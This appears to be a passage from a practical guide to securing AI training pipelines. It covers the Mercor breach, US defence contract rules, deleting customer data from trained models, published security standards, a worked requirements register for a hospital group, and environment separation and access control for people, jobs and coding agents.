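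A 2026 breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data, tested what such contracts can achieve. Mercor's customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group had planted code in the library to collect passwords and keys.

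Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples, and Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim. Reports that the thieves also obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Contractors also sued Mercor. Bindley's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists the material allegedly exposed, including recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

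Better supplier contracts could have reduced the damage. The malicious code was available for only a few hours, so a contract requiring the supplier to wait several days before installing new library versions, except for urgent security fixes, would probably have kept it out. A clause requiring prompt deletion of finished batches would have left less to steal. Customers with the right to early notice, a copy of the forensic report and suspension of work could have acted quickly without arguing over whether they were allowed to.

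Mercor's customers had no contract with LiteLLM's maintainers, so no clause could have bound the maintainers, who, like most open-source developers, offer their code without a warranty. Compensation also cannot make a leaked training method secret again. Screenshots of a labeller's screen may contain the customer's data, and a clause that covers only "customer datasets" could miss them. The agreement should therefore cover every copy of that data in any form, including monitoring records.

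The threat of losing business is a useful but limited incentive. By July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation. The insurer's masking of names is more dependable because thieves cannot steal the names from the labelling firm if it never received them.

### Section 1513 and defence contracts

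Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 is an attempt to put AI security into contracts on a very large scale. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers an acquired system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include:

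- source code
- model weights and other numerical parameters
- details of the methods and algorithms
- data used in development
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy

That is much broader than California's clause on unreleased weights. Evaluation software belongs on the list because someone with access to it can alter the tests to get a tampered model approved, or read them and build a model to pass.

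The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, along with monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements must be proportional to the risk that theft of the technology or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. The statute doesn't fix the number of levels, but the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The framework gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most.

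A laboratory selling the department its best model could therefore have to guard the weights almost as strictly as the government guards its own secret systems. A company supplying a small model for sorting maintenance requests should face much lighter requirements. The statute also calls for requirements that differ by task, so a firm that only hosts a model need not meet every rule written for the firm that trained it.

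The framework does not bind contractors by itself. The Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for defence contracts, or "take other similar action". Contracting officers would then put the resulting clause into contracts. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo from DARS, the office that maintains the rulebook, shows that part 240 of the rulebook covers information and supply chain security, so that is the part for contractors to watch for changes.

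Section 1513 applies to entities that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. A labelling firm working for such a contractor has no agreement with the department, so the duties would reach it only by flow-down from the contractor. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* expects them to extend "deep into the supply chain" regardless of company size. It also warns of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. A careless promise about security in a defence contract can therefore cost far more than ordinary damages.

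Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. There is a reasonable case for this, since requiring a second person to approve each copy of the weights might take a laboratory minutes, while moving training to an isolated cluster might take months. Rules that drive away the best suppliers could also leave the department with worse systems. But suppliers can estimate the cost of a three-month delay, while nobody can say with confidence how much a control reduces the chance of a theft that might go unnoticed, so an official who counts only the measurable costs will tend to choose weak security.

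The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the statute set no deadline for the framework itself, but required a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and was not final until autumn 2025. CMMC's own future is uncertain because the Pentagon has suspended its second phase, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

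The neighbouring Section 1512 covers the department's own security and required a department-wide policy within 180 days (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address named threats, including model tampering and serialization attacks, in which a saved model file carries code that runs when someone opens it. The department also had to give Congress a review of its AI security practices by 31 August 2026. The statute doesn't require the department to publish the review, so contractors may not learn which gaps the department found.

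Congress may add more duties. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A company hoping to sell to the Pentagon can't yet know the final terms. It can still list its weights, code, data and evaluation tools now and record who has access to each, because any plausible version of the framework would need that information.

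### When a customer wants its data deleted from a trained model

Suppose the haulage company ends its contract, which says: *The supplier shall delete all customer data within 30 days.* Of the 200,000 letters used to fine-tune the insurer's model, 6,000 came from the company's drivers. The insurer deletes those 6,000 letters but keeps using the model, and the haulage company objects.

If the contract never allowed training, the insurer breached it by training the model, before anyone mentioned deletion. If the contract allowed training but didn't define "customer data", then on the narrowest reading the insurer must remove the letters, their labels and all copies, including those in notebooks, trackers and backups. It can keep the model, because the model is a set of numbers shaped by many customers' letters. This reading protects the other customers, who would otherwise lose a working service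 because of 3% of the training data.

A second reading depends on whether anyone can recover the letters from the weights. If the model will complete a driver's medical history when given the first line, it is in effect a copy in another format, and deleting the original files has not ended the exposure. This seems the fairest interpretation of an undefined term, since it follows the purpose of the clause. It is also the hardest to apply, because a tester can prove that a model has memorised a letter by getting it to reproduce the text, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a better one would fail.

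The broadest reading covers everything the insurer made from the data, even if no letter can be recovered from it, on the ground that the insurer should not keep profiting from data it has to give up. A contract can require this explicitly, as the early GSA draft did. It required deletion of government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned models, with "all copies, backups and derivatives thereof". The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the same remedy in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models developed with users' photographs. But that order settled allegations that the company had deceived its users, so it offers limited help in interpreting a contract between businesses that agreed to training.

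The only technical option that fully satisfies the broadest reading is to delete the model and its checkpoints, then fine-tune the originally downloaded model again without the 6,000 letters. The insurer's fine-tuning took 1.4 × 10^19 operations, which a modern AI chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would repeat in roughly ten hours. Testing and approving the new model would take longer. A laboratory that had mixed a customer's data into a training run of 10^26 operations would need 100,000 such chips for about a month to repeat it.

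Developers can make a customer's data easier to remove by planning for it. They can train a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights that works alongside the shared model) for each customer and delete it when the customer leaves. They can also split the data into groups, train one model on each and combine the answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Both methods add complexity and often reduce accuracy, because each adapter or model learns from less data.

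Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples by adjusting the finished weights. They take much less computation than retraining a large model, but researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed material after a little further training. A filter that blocks the drivers' details in the model's answers is weaker still, because anyone who has the weights can run them without it. Either measure might reduce harm until a new model is ready, but neither would justify signing a certificate of deletion.

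Every option except the filter depends on knowing which letters came from the haulage company. If the data team removed customer names for privacy and kept no separate key, it can't identify the 6,000 letters or prove that a new training set excludes them. A restricted table linking record numbers to customers solves this, provided the contract lets the insurer keep the numbers as evidence after it deletes the letters.

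A clause that settled the matter in advance could read:

*The supplier may train models on the customer's records. Within 60 days of termination it shall delete the records, their labels and all weights trained on them or on the outputs of such weights, including checkpoints and adapters. Backups shall expire within a further 90 days, and the supplier shall not restore them in the meantime. The supplier may keep record numbers and file hashes as evidence, and shall certify the deletion in writing.*

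The insurer could accept this because it can retrain overnight and has 60 days for testing. If it wanted to keep the model, it could offer a lower price in exchange for a clause that expressly exempts trained weights from deletion, perhaps on condition that the model passes an agreed extraction test. A laboratory should not accept the strict version for data that goes into its largest training runs. It should keep that customer's records out of those runs, or use them only to train an adapter that it is willing to discard.

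## Published standards, internal policy and the requirements register

Few companies can negotiate every security term as carefully as that deletion clause. Published standards save them much of the work. A standard is a set of requirements or recommendations that a recognised body issues for anyone to adopt. It becomes binding only when a law refers to it, a contract includes it or a company commits to it.

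Standards supplement laws and contracts with requirements that are easier to check. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security, so the insurer and a regulator could argue for months about whether the insurer should have released hashes of its model files. If a standard requires hashes, an auditor can check for them in minutes. Only some provisions are that clear, and a company should find out which ones before it promises a customer that it will follow the whole standard.

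### ETSI EN 304 223

The European baseline for AI security is EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It began as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard groups 13 principles into five phases.

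| Phase | Principles | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Assess the risks of an outside component before using it |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Rerun evaluations on any released model the company intends to use |
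| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Explain where and how the system uses and stores people's data |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what users and the system do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete data and configuration details securely when retiring a model |

Each principle contains numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a provision a company has to meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI bans the word "must" from its standards except in quotations, so readers don't have to guess how binding it is.

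The difference between "shall" and "should" matters for training data from public sources. Developers *shall* document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. They *should* record at least the source (such as the address of each web page) and the date and time of collection. A developer that writes "news sites, collected in 2025, used for fine-tuning" has arguably met the mandatory part, but couldn't use that record to check for a poisoned page. A careful company should therefore make the optional details compulsory in its own policy.

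The provision on dedicated environments is stricter. Developers shall create separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce the separation and least privilege. Training data from non-public sources may exist only in the training and development environments. The insurer therefore cannot keep a folder of letters on a laptop or a spare copy on the live claims server. The provision is less clear about retraining on last month's letters, which necessarily also exist in the live system. The sensible reading is that the rule covers the copies made for training, and the insurer should record that interpretation.

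Developers, system operators and data custodians shall keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on each other. If the inventory shows which datasets each checkpoint was trained on, the insurer can find every model that a bad dataset affected.

The requirement to publish hashes is easy to check but also easy to meet badly. If a developer posts the hash on the same download page as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. The developer needs to publish the hash through a separate channel or sign it with a key that the download server doesn't hold.

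Other parts of the standard are as open-ended as a statute. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, whether the model is a clinic's small classifier or an AI laboratory's best model. A laboratory would need a different standard for weight security.

ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. The exclusion is reasonable for a student's experiment that ends with a thesis. It no longer fits if a university team trains a model on hospital data, gets good results and then offers the model to the hospital. By then, the team may be unable to reconstruct records it never kept. A research group that might deploy its model would do better to follow the provisions on data records and inventories from the first day. The exclusion does not affect data protection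 law.

### Choosing among the main standards

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management system — Requirements* (2022), usually shortened to ISO/IEC 27001, applies to any organisation, whether or not it uses AI. It sets out how to run a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to handle security. An annex lists 93 possible controls, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

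An organisation may leave out controls from the annex, but it must justify each omission in a Statement of Applicability. It also decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so a genuine certificate could exclude the training cluster. A customer should ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability as well as the certificate.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same kind of management system to AI. It covers safety, fairness, transparency and data quality as well as security. Unlike 27001, it requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Its annex has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs, a consultancy. The European standards body CEN approved the text without changes in March 2026, according to the standard's European edition.

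NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, is much closer to developers' work. It adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software, and developers should use the two together. One addition is that developers should also keep models, weights, pipelines and reward models (which score another model's answers during training) in secure code storage. Booth and colleagues call the guidance a starting point rather than a checklist, and expect each organisation to adapt it. A buyer and a developer can still agree in a contract which practices the developer will follow and how it will attest to them.

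NIST is also writing overlays for AI. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a way to customise general security controls for a particular technology or setting. NIST's January outline (2026) shows the intended level of detail. Under least privilege, for example, an organisation is to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need. The outline is written for organisations that already have NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small company without them would find the overlay incomplete.

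The overlays are running late. NIST planned to issue the first two volumes as public drafts by the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, a quarter that ended in June. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The volume for AI developers comes after the first two, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST renamed the project because a September executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

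The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the longest list of controls in this group. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives, 13 of them for model security, in 18 domains, and a questionnaire of 320 questions. At least one control is too broad to be precise. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), it is to "verify compliance with all relevant standards, regulations, legal/contractual, and statutory requirements", which a company could do only if it already had a finished requirements register.

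The matrix is most useful for finding duplicate requirements, because the Alliance has compared it with other frameworks. By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and does not cover 5. The EU AI Act fully covers only 50 and does not cover 85. The comparison shows where the matrix goes further than the Act, so it doesn't establish that a company using the matrix would comply with the Act.

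| Document | Main purpose | Detail | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Short provisions, some exact and some open | None from ETSI, which publishes a companion guide to assessing conformity |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing information security of any kind | Full on process, brief on each control, nothing specific to AI | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI responsibly, including security | Full on process, with controls specific to AI | Yes |
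| Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Practices and tasks for engineers | No |
| NIST overlays | Adapting general security controls to AI | Likely to be high, but unfinished | No |
| Bregkou, AI Controls Matrix | One list of controls for AI and cloud services | High in number, uneven in precision | Yes, at two levels |

Certificates for the matrix vary in strength. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company can reach the first level by assessing itself with the questionnaire, while the second requires an independent assessment.

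If customers ask for a certificate, a practical choice for a company like the insurer is ISO/IEC 27001, plus ETSI's provisions for the AI work. A second management system under 42001 makes sense mainly when customers request it or when the company's models make important decisions about people. A large laboratory could hold every certificate in the table and still lack adequate protection against government spies, because none of these documents sets a level of security for that threat.

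### What internal policy has to cover

Internal policy sets the requirements that no outsider demands, and it has to fill the gaps that standards leave open. For example, ETSI tells system operators to choose controls by weighing factors such as cost, in line with the company's risk tolerance. An operator that has never decided its risk tolerance can't apply that provision consistently.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the limit this sets for a particular activity. The insurer's board might accept interruptions to training much more readily than leaks of medical details. Its policy could then allow the cluster to be down for up to three days, but forbid the release of any model that reproduces a customer's letter in testing. A board that declares "zero appetite" for every risk doesn't help its engineers choose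 which controls to use when they can't afford them all.

Boards usually follow these decisions through a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) recommends using technology risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. A requirements register instead lists what must be true. Linking each requirement to the risk it reduces lets a board see which risk it would accept by refusing to pay for a control.

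Trade secret protection also depends on internal policy. The insurer may care a great deal if a rival learns its labelling rules or the data mixture that made its model work, even though its customers have no reason to. EU and US law protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. If every contractor could open the experiment tracker, a court might find that the insurer had no secret to protect. The policy should list the secrets, specify who may see them and require a record of access.

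A large laboratory's internal policy also includes its published safety commitments, many of which are conditional. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold in Anthropic's policy. A commitment like that needs two entries in the register. One states the security required once a model crosses the threshold. The other requires someone to test for the threshold early enough to put that security in place, since it can't protect weights that have already been stolen.

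The register should quote a laboratory's published commitments exactly. The laboratory made them voluntarily, but under California's law on large developers it can face penalties for not following them.

### Building the register step by step

Control 5.31 of ISO/IEC 27001 already calls for an organisation to identify and document the legal and contractual requirements that affect its security, record how it meets them and keep this information up to date. A requirements register does this and also covers requirements from standards and internal policy. An organisation can build one in seven steps.

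1. **List the sources.** Include every law, contract, adopted standard and internal policy that could apply to the project. Record the ones that turn out not to apply, with the reason, so that nobody has to repeat the analysis.
2. **Extract the clauses.** Copy each security duty in its original words, with its clause number. Split any clause that contains two duties. ETSI's provision on dedicated environments, for instance, requires both separation and least privilege.
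3. **Merge the duplicates.** Group clauses that demand the same result and write one requirement that a tester could check. Keep a reference to every clause behind it.
4. **Keep the strictest version.** If one source allows 72 hours and another 24, write 24. This works only when the clauses measure the same thing. A duty to keep a record and a duty to delete it have no strictest version, and somebody has to resolve the conflict.
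5. **Assign a control and its evidence.** Decide what will meet the requirement and what record will show that it works. ISO/IEC 42001 warns in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect, which is why the existence of a control is not enough evidence.
6. **Assign an owner.** Name one job holder with the authority to fix a failure. A committee can't be on call when a control fails at night.
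7. **Record exceptions with an end date.** State which requirement the organisation isn't meeting, why, what reduces the risk in the meantime, who approved this and when it ends.

The references in the third step help when a source changes. If a contract ends, the owner can see which requirements depended only on that contract and which another source still supports. Without the references, a company tends to keep every old rule because nobody dares to remove it.

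Two clauses should be merged into one requirement only if the same test would show that the organisation meets both. A single requirement that "all sensitive data is secure" would cover dozens of clauses but be too vague to test.

The US defence department's guide to tailoring security controls for AI, DoD (2025), similarly lets system owners depart from the usual controls if they document this in the system's security plan. They must track any remaining risk until they have closed it. An end date adds pressure to close the risk, because an exception without one easily becomes permanent. A good rule is that each renewal needs approval from someone more senior than the last approver.

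Who can grant an exception to a requirement depends on where the requirement comes from. Management can suspend its own policy, but nobody inside the company can waive a law, and only the other party can waive a contract term. A company can depart from a standard it adopted voluntarily, though it may lose a certificate or break a promise to a customer.

### A hospital group's register

Suppose a European hospital group downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 60,000 discharge letters to suggest billing codes for each hospital stay. The group trains the model on rented GPUs and licenses it to an outside hospital, which runs it on its own machines.

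The project team starts with nine sources. Two produce no security clauses. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, in the lawyers' view, because the task is administrative, and the downloaded model's licence deals only with copyright notices and permitted uses. The other seven are:

- the GDPR
- the national law implementing NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers many hospitals
- the contract with the GPU host
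- the licence agreement with the second hospital
- ETSI EN 304 223, which the group has chosen to follow
- ISO/IEC 27001, for which the group already has a certificate
- the group's internal policy

The team extracts 29 clauses on training, release and incidents and merges them into eight requirements. A complete register would have more rows, on subjects such as staff training and building security.

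| Requirement | Clauses merged | Control | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training copies of letters exist only in the training environment | GDPR 32; ETSI 5.2.2-3 (separation); ISO/IEC 27001 5.34 | Separate cloud account that blocks downloads | Log of a monthly attempt to copy out a dummy letter | Head of infrastructure |
| 2. Each account can reach only the data, code and weights its current task needs | GPU contract; ETSI 5.2.2-1 and 5.2.2-3 (least privilege); ISO/IEC 27001 5.15 and 5.18 | Access by project role, expiring after 90 days | Quarterly comparison of accounts with current tasks | Security manager |
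| 3. The inventory shows every dataset, checkpoint and released model, and what each came from | NIS2 law; ETSI 5.2.1-1; ISO/IEC 27001 5.9 | Pipeline adds an entry whenever it saves a file | Quarterly check of 50 random files | MLOps lead |
| 4. For five years, the group can trace each model version to the batches of letters that trained it | Licence agreement; ETSI 5.1.2-3 and 5.2.4-1.1 | Training record without patient details | Twice-yearly exercise tracing one version | Head of medical records |
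| 5. After the group accepts an erasure request, no training copy of the letter remains after one month, and no model trained on it remains in service after three | GDPR 12 and 17; internal policy | Deletion program and quarterly retraining | Deletion log and list of versions in service | Head of data science |
| 6. Everyone entitled to notice of a serious incident receives it within 24 hours of discovery | GDPR 33; NIS2 law; licence agreement; ETSI 5.2.2-5; ISO/IEC 27001 5.24 | Duty officer with a contact list and draft notices | Timed drill twice a year | Security manager |
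| 7. The second hospital runs exactly the files the group approved | Licence agreement; ETSI 5.2.1-2 and 5.2.4-1.2 | Hashes sent separately and checked before installation | Yearly test with an altered file | MLOps lead |
| 8. No released model reproduces identifiable text from a letter in the agreed extraction test | Licence agreement; ETSI 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-4; internal policy | A tester outside the project tries to extract letters before each release | Signed test report | Medical director |

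The sixth row uses the strictest of three deadlines. The GDPR gives the group 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, the licence agreement gives it 48 hours to tell the second hospital, and the NIS2 law requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. A 24-hour deadline satisfies all three, though the notices still differ because each recipient needs different information. The group limits the row to serious incidents, since applying the shortest deadline to every misdirected email would exhaust the duty officer. Minor breaches have a separate row with the GDPR's 72-hour deadline.

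In the eighth row, internal policy is stricter than the ETSI standard, which only recommends checking whether users could reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. The group requires this check because the second hospital will hold the weights, so the group cannot limit how many queries the hospital's staff run.

The ETSI standard supplies 11 of the 29 clauses and contributes to every row except the fifth. It covers disposing of data when an organisation retires or transfers a model, but not removing one person's letter while the model stays in use, so a group that followed only the standard would have missed that requirement.

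### Keeping training records and erasing personal data

The fourth and fifth rows conflict. The group has promised to trace each model version to its training data for five years. But a patient may have the right to have a letter erased from that data, for instance after withdrawing consent to its use. If the training record contains the letter, the group can't erase the letter and also keep the record intact for five years.

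The law takes priority here. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, but a voluntary standard or a private contract doesn't count as such a law. The group must keep the patient's medical record, so the original letter stays in the clinical system, but that duty doesn't justify keeping the training copy.

ETSI requires an audit trail covering the management of datasets and models, but the trail doesn't have to contain the data itself, which makes the conflict much smaller. For each letter, the team can store a random record number, the month of copying, the hospital it came from, the results of any checks for tampering and the model versions trained on it. A separate, restricted table links the record numbers to patients.

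The team also wants a hash of each letter so that it can later prove nobody altered the dataset. The original letters remain in the clinical system, so anyone with access to them could compute an ordinary hash of a patient's letter, find the match in the training record and learn that the letter was used. The team can prevent this by adding a different long random number to each letter before computing the hash, and storing those numbers only in the restricted table.

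When the group accepts an erasure request, it deletes the training copy, its labels and the patient's row in the restricted table, including the random number. The hash stays in the training record, but nobody can match it to a letter any longer. The group can still show that record 48,213 arrived in March, passed its checks, helped to train version 3 and was erased in September. The data protection officer should confirm that nothing left in the record could identify the patient. If a hospital sent very few letters, even its name and the month might be enough to identify someone.

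With this solution, investigators who later suspect that someone planted false letters can't read the erased ones. An attacker who got text into the data might even request erasure to destroy the evidence. That is unlikely with letters written by doctors, but more plausible for the insurer, whose customers write their own. Running the tampering checks before each deletion reduces the risk. If an investigation has already begun, the GDPR's exception for legal claims may allow the group to keep the relevant letters until it ends.

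The patient's letter also influenced the weights, and the second hospital has a copy of those. The group's policy allows three months to replace them, which quarterly retraining normally achieves. Suppose version 4 fails its accuracy tests and version 3 has to stay in service for longer. The register entry might read:

*Exception to requirement 5. Version 3 remains in service at both hospitals after the three-month limit because version 4 failed testing. A tester tried to extract the erased letter from version 3 and failed. Approved by the chief executive. Ends on 31 January, when both hospitals will install version 4 or stop using the model.*

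The chief executive can approve this exception because the three-month limit comes from internal policy. The exception also depends on the data protection officer's written conclusion that the weights do not contain the patient's personal data. If a tester extracts part of the letter before 31 January, that conclusion is wrong and the exception ends the same day.

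## Separated environments and controlled access

The hospital group's register requires training copies of letters to stay in the training environment. This separation limits what anyone or anything in a given environment can reach. The register also requires access control, which limits who may reach the data there, by giving each account only the access its current task needs.

Environment separation and access control can each fail while the other still works. If a thief logs in with a data scientist's password, the login system can't distinguish between them, but a training environment with no route to the internet still makes it hard to steal the letters in bulk. Only permissions, not separation, can stop an employee who already works inside the environment from opening another project's letters out of curiosity.

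Separation and access control need different tests. An engineer tests separation by attempting a forbidden connection from an account that has every permission, and tests access control by connecting from a permitted place with an account that lacks permission. A folder called "training" on the production server fails the separation test no matter how carefully the company sets its permissions, because the server's administrators can open it from the production system.

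### Development, training, evaluation and production

A sensible minimum is four environments, each in its own network segment. A segment is a part of the network whose incoming and outgoing traffic must pass through a control point such as a firewall. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends segmentation for sensitive infrastructure and intrusion detection for cloud training environments.

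| Environment | What it needs | What it should be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Code, approved libraries and the data under study | Production systems and the secrets used for releases |
| Training | Reviewed code, the training data and storage for checkpoints | The internet, the test data and production systems |
| Evaluation | The candidate model and the test data | The internet, the training storage and production systems |
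| Production | The approved model and live requests | Training data, checkpoints and notebooks |

Companies are most likely to skip the boundary between training and evaluation. If the insurer's training jobs can read the test letters, an engineer may train on them by accident, and the model will then score well on letters it has already seen. Evaluation can also be the most dangerous of the four environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may behave worse than the released versions.

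Some material has to move between environments, and DoD calls for controls on that movement, with both manual and automated code review. At the insurer, a data scientist would submit a script to the code store rather than copy it straight from a notebook to the cluster. A colleague would review the script, a scanner would check it, and the pipeline would fetch the approved version.

Egress rules should block all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. The insurer's training job needs to reach only the letter storage, the checkpoint storage, the experiment tracker and the log store. The rules should name the insurer's own storage, because a rule that allows traffic to a cloud provider's entire storage service would let an intruder send the letters to their own account with the same provider. Limits on the volume of outgoing traffic can also slow the theft of model weights.

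A job that can read live web pages can also send data out, because every page request carries an address and the program making the request can put data in that address. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored version of the web during training. Requests to a stored copy never leave the company, but somebody has to build the copy and it goes out of date.

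Data scientists need more freedom during development because they look things up online all day. The insurer can let them browse on their laptops while the notebooks run in a network segment with no route to the internet. This works only if they can't copy or download letters from the notebook to the laptop.

The strictest option is an air gap, which means no network connection to the outside. People then have to carry updates and data in by hand, and attackers will try to get in through the drives they carry. DoD mentions air-gapping and segmentation as possible ways to protect high-performance computing resources from disruption. For a company that rents its cluster, segmentation is usually the only practical choice.

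### Schedulers, updates and scarce computing time

Anyone who can submit a job to a job scheduler can run code on the cluster, which is why weak authentication did so much harm in the ShadowRay attacks. The scheduler should require a login for every submission, accept connections only from the development segment and the pipeline, and run each job with the submitter's permissions. If it runs every job as an administrator, users can bypass the limits the company has set on them.

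A training job needs to add its own results to the experiment tracker, but it doesn't need to edit earlier ones. If it has permission to edit them, someone can use that access to make a poor model look like the best candidate without changing the model. The insurer's tracker should therefore accept new entries from a job and reject changes to old ones.

Both programs and the machines they run on need security updates. Updating is awkward during a long training run, because a restart wastes computing time and a new version of a library can change the results. DoD's procedure is to scan the infrastructure, fix any high or critical findings and then test the model again to make sure that the fixes haven't harmed it. If the team can't fix a finding before deployment, the official responsible must either refuse to authorise the system or justify authorising it in writing. A company could require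 that no training machine run software with a known critical flaw for more than seven days. The team can meet this deadline during a long run by stopping after a checkpoint, updating the machines and resuming.

Checkpoints also limit how much work an attack on availability can destroy. If a laboratory trains on 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash at a random moment wastes half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the loss is $100,000. Saving every ten minutes would reduce the average loss to about $17,000, but it would create six times as many copies of the weights, and the laboratory has to protect each copy until it deletes it. The insurer trains for about ten hours on one chip, so losing the whole run would cost it about $20.

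The insurer is more likely to suffer from a queue for computing capacity. If another department or an intruder fills the rented cluster, an urgent retraining job can't start. The insurer can reduce this risk with project quotas, some reserved capacity and an alert when a project uses far more than usual. RAND also recommends allowing only authorised users to start or change model training.

### Accounts for people, jobs and coding agents

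Every person needs an individual account, because investigators can't tell who did what on a shared one. RAND recommends multifactor login for all access to data in the cloud. If an administrator always has full powers, an intruder who takes over the account gets them too. It is safer to grant those powers for a stated task and remove them after an hour or two.

Automated jobs need their own identities too, because if every step of the insurer's pipeline uses one account, a flaw in the program that imports letters can expose the model registry. With separate accounts, the import step can write letters and nothing else, the training step can read letters and write checkpoints, and the release step can read approved models. DoD likewise advises limiting which actions each user and system may carry out, as well as who may log in.

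Jobs should prove their identity with short-lived credentials. The insurer's scheduler could issue a token that expires after an hour and renew it for as long as the job runs. A token that ends up in an error log will probably have expired by the time anyone finds it. Short lifetimes give much less protection against an intruder inside the running job, who can use each new token as it arrives.

Some secrets can't expire so quickly, such as a key for an outside labelling service. These belong in a secrets manager, a program that stores them in encrypted form, releases them only to approved accounts and records each request. Any malicious library running beside keys left in code or settings files can read them, as LiteLLM's users found in 2026. The company also has to be able to replace a secret quickly, which is difficult if nobody knows which programs use it. A suitable requirement would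 be that *the insurer can replace any secret within four hours, after which the old one no longer works*. As evidence, an engineer could replace a randomly chosen secret each quarter and check that the old one fails. After a real break-in, the team has to shut the intruder out before it issues new secrets, or the intruder will steal those too.

AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, fit neither category well. An agent acts for a person, and the easiest way to set one up is to let it use that person's account. It can then access everything that person can. It also reads web pages, error messages and other people's code, any of which may contain text written to mislead it. ETSI requires that an AI system's permissions on the other systems it interacts with be limited to what its function requires, and that the risk be assessed.

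An agent that repairs the insurer's program for loading letters needs to read one code repository, run tests on invented letters and propose a change. It doesn't need access to real letters, the cluster or any secrets. It should have its own account, which closes when the task ends, and the log should record both the agent and the person who started it.

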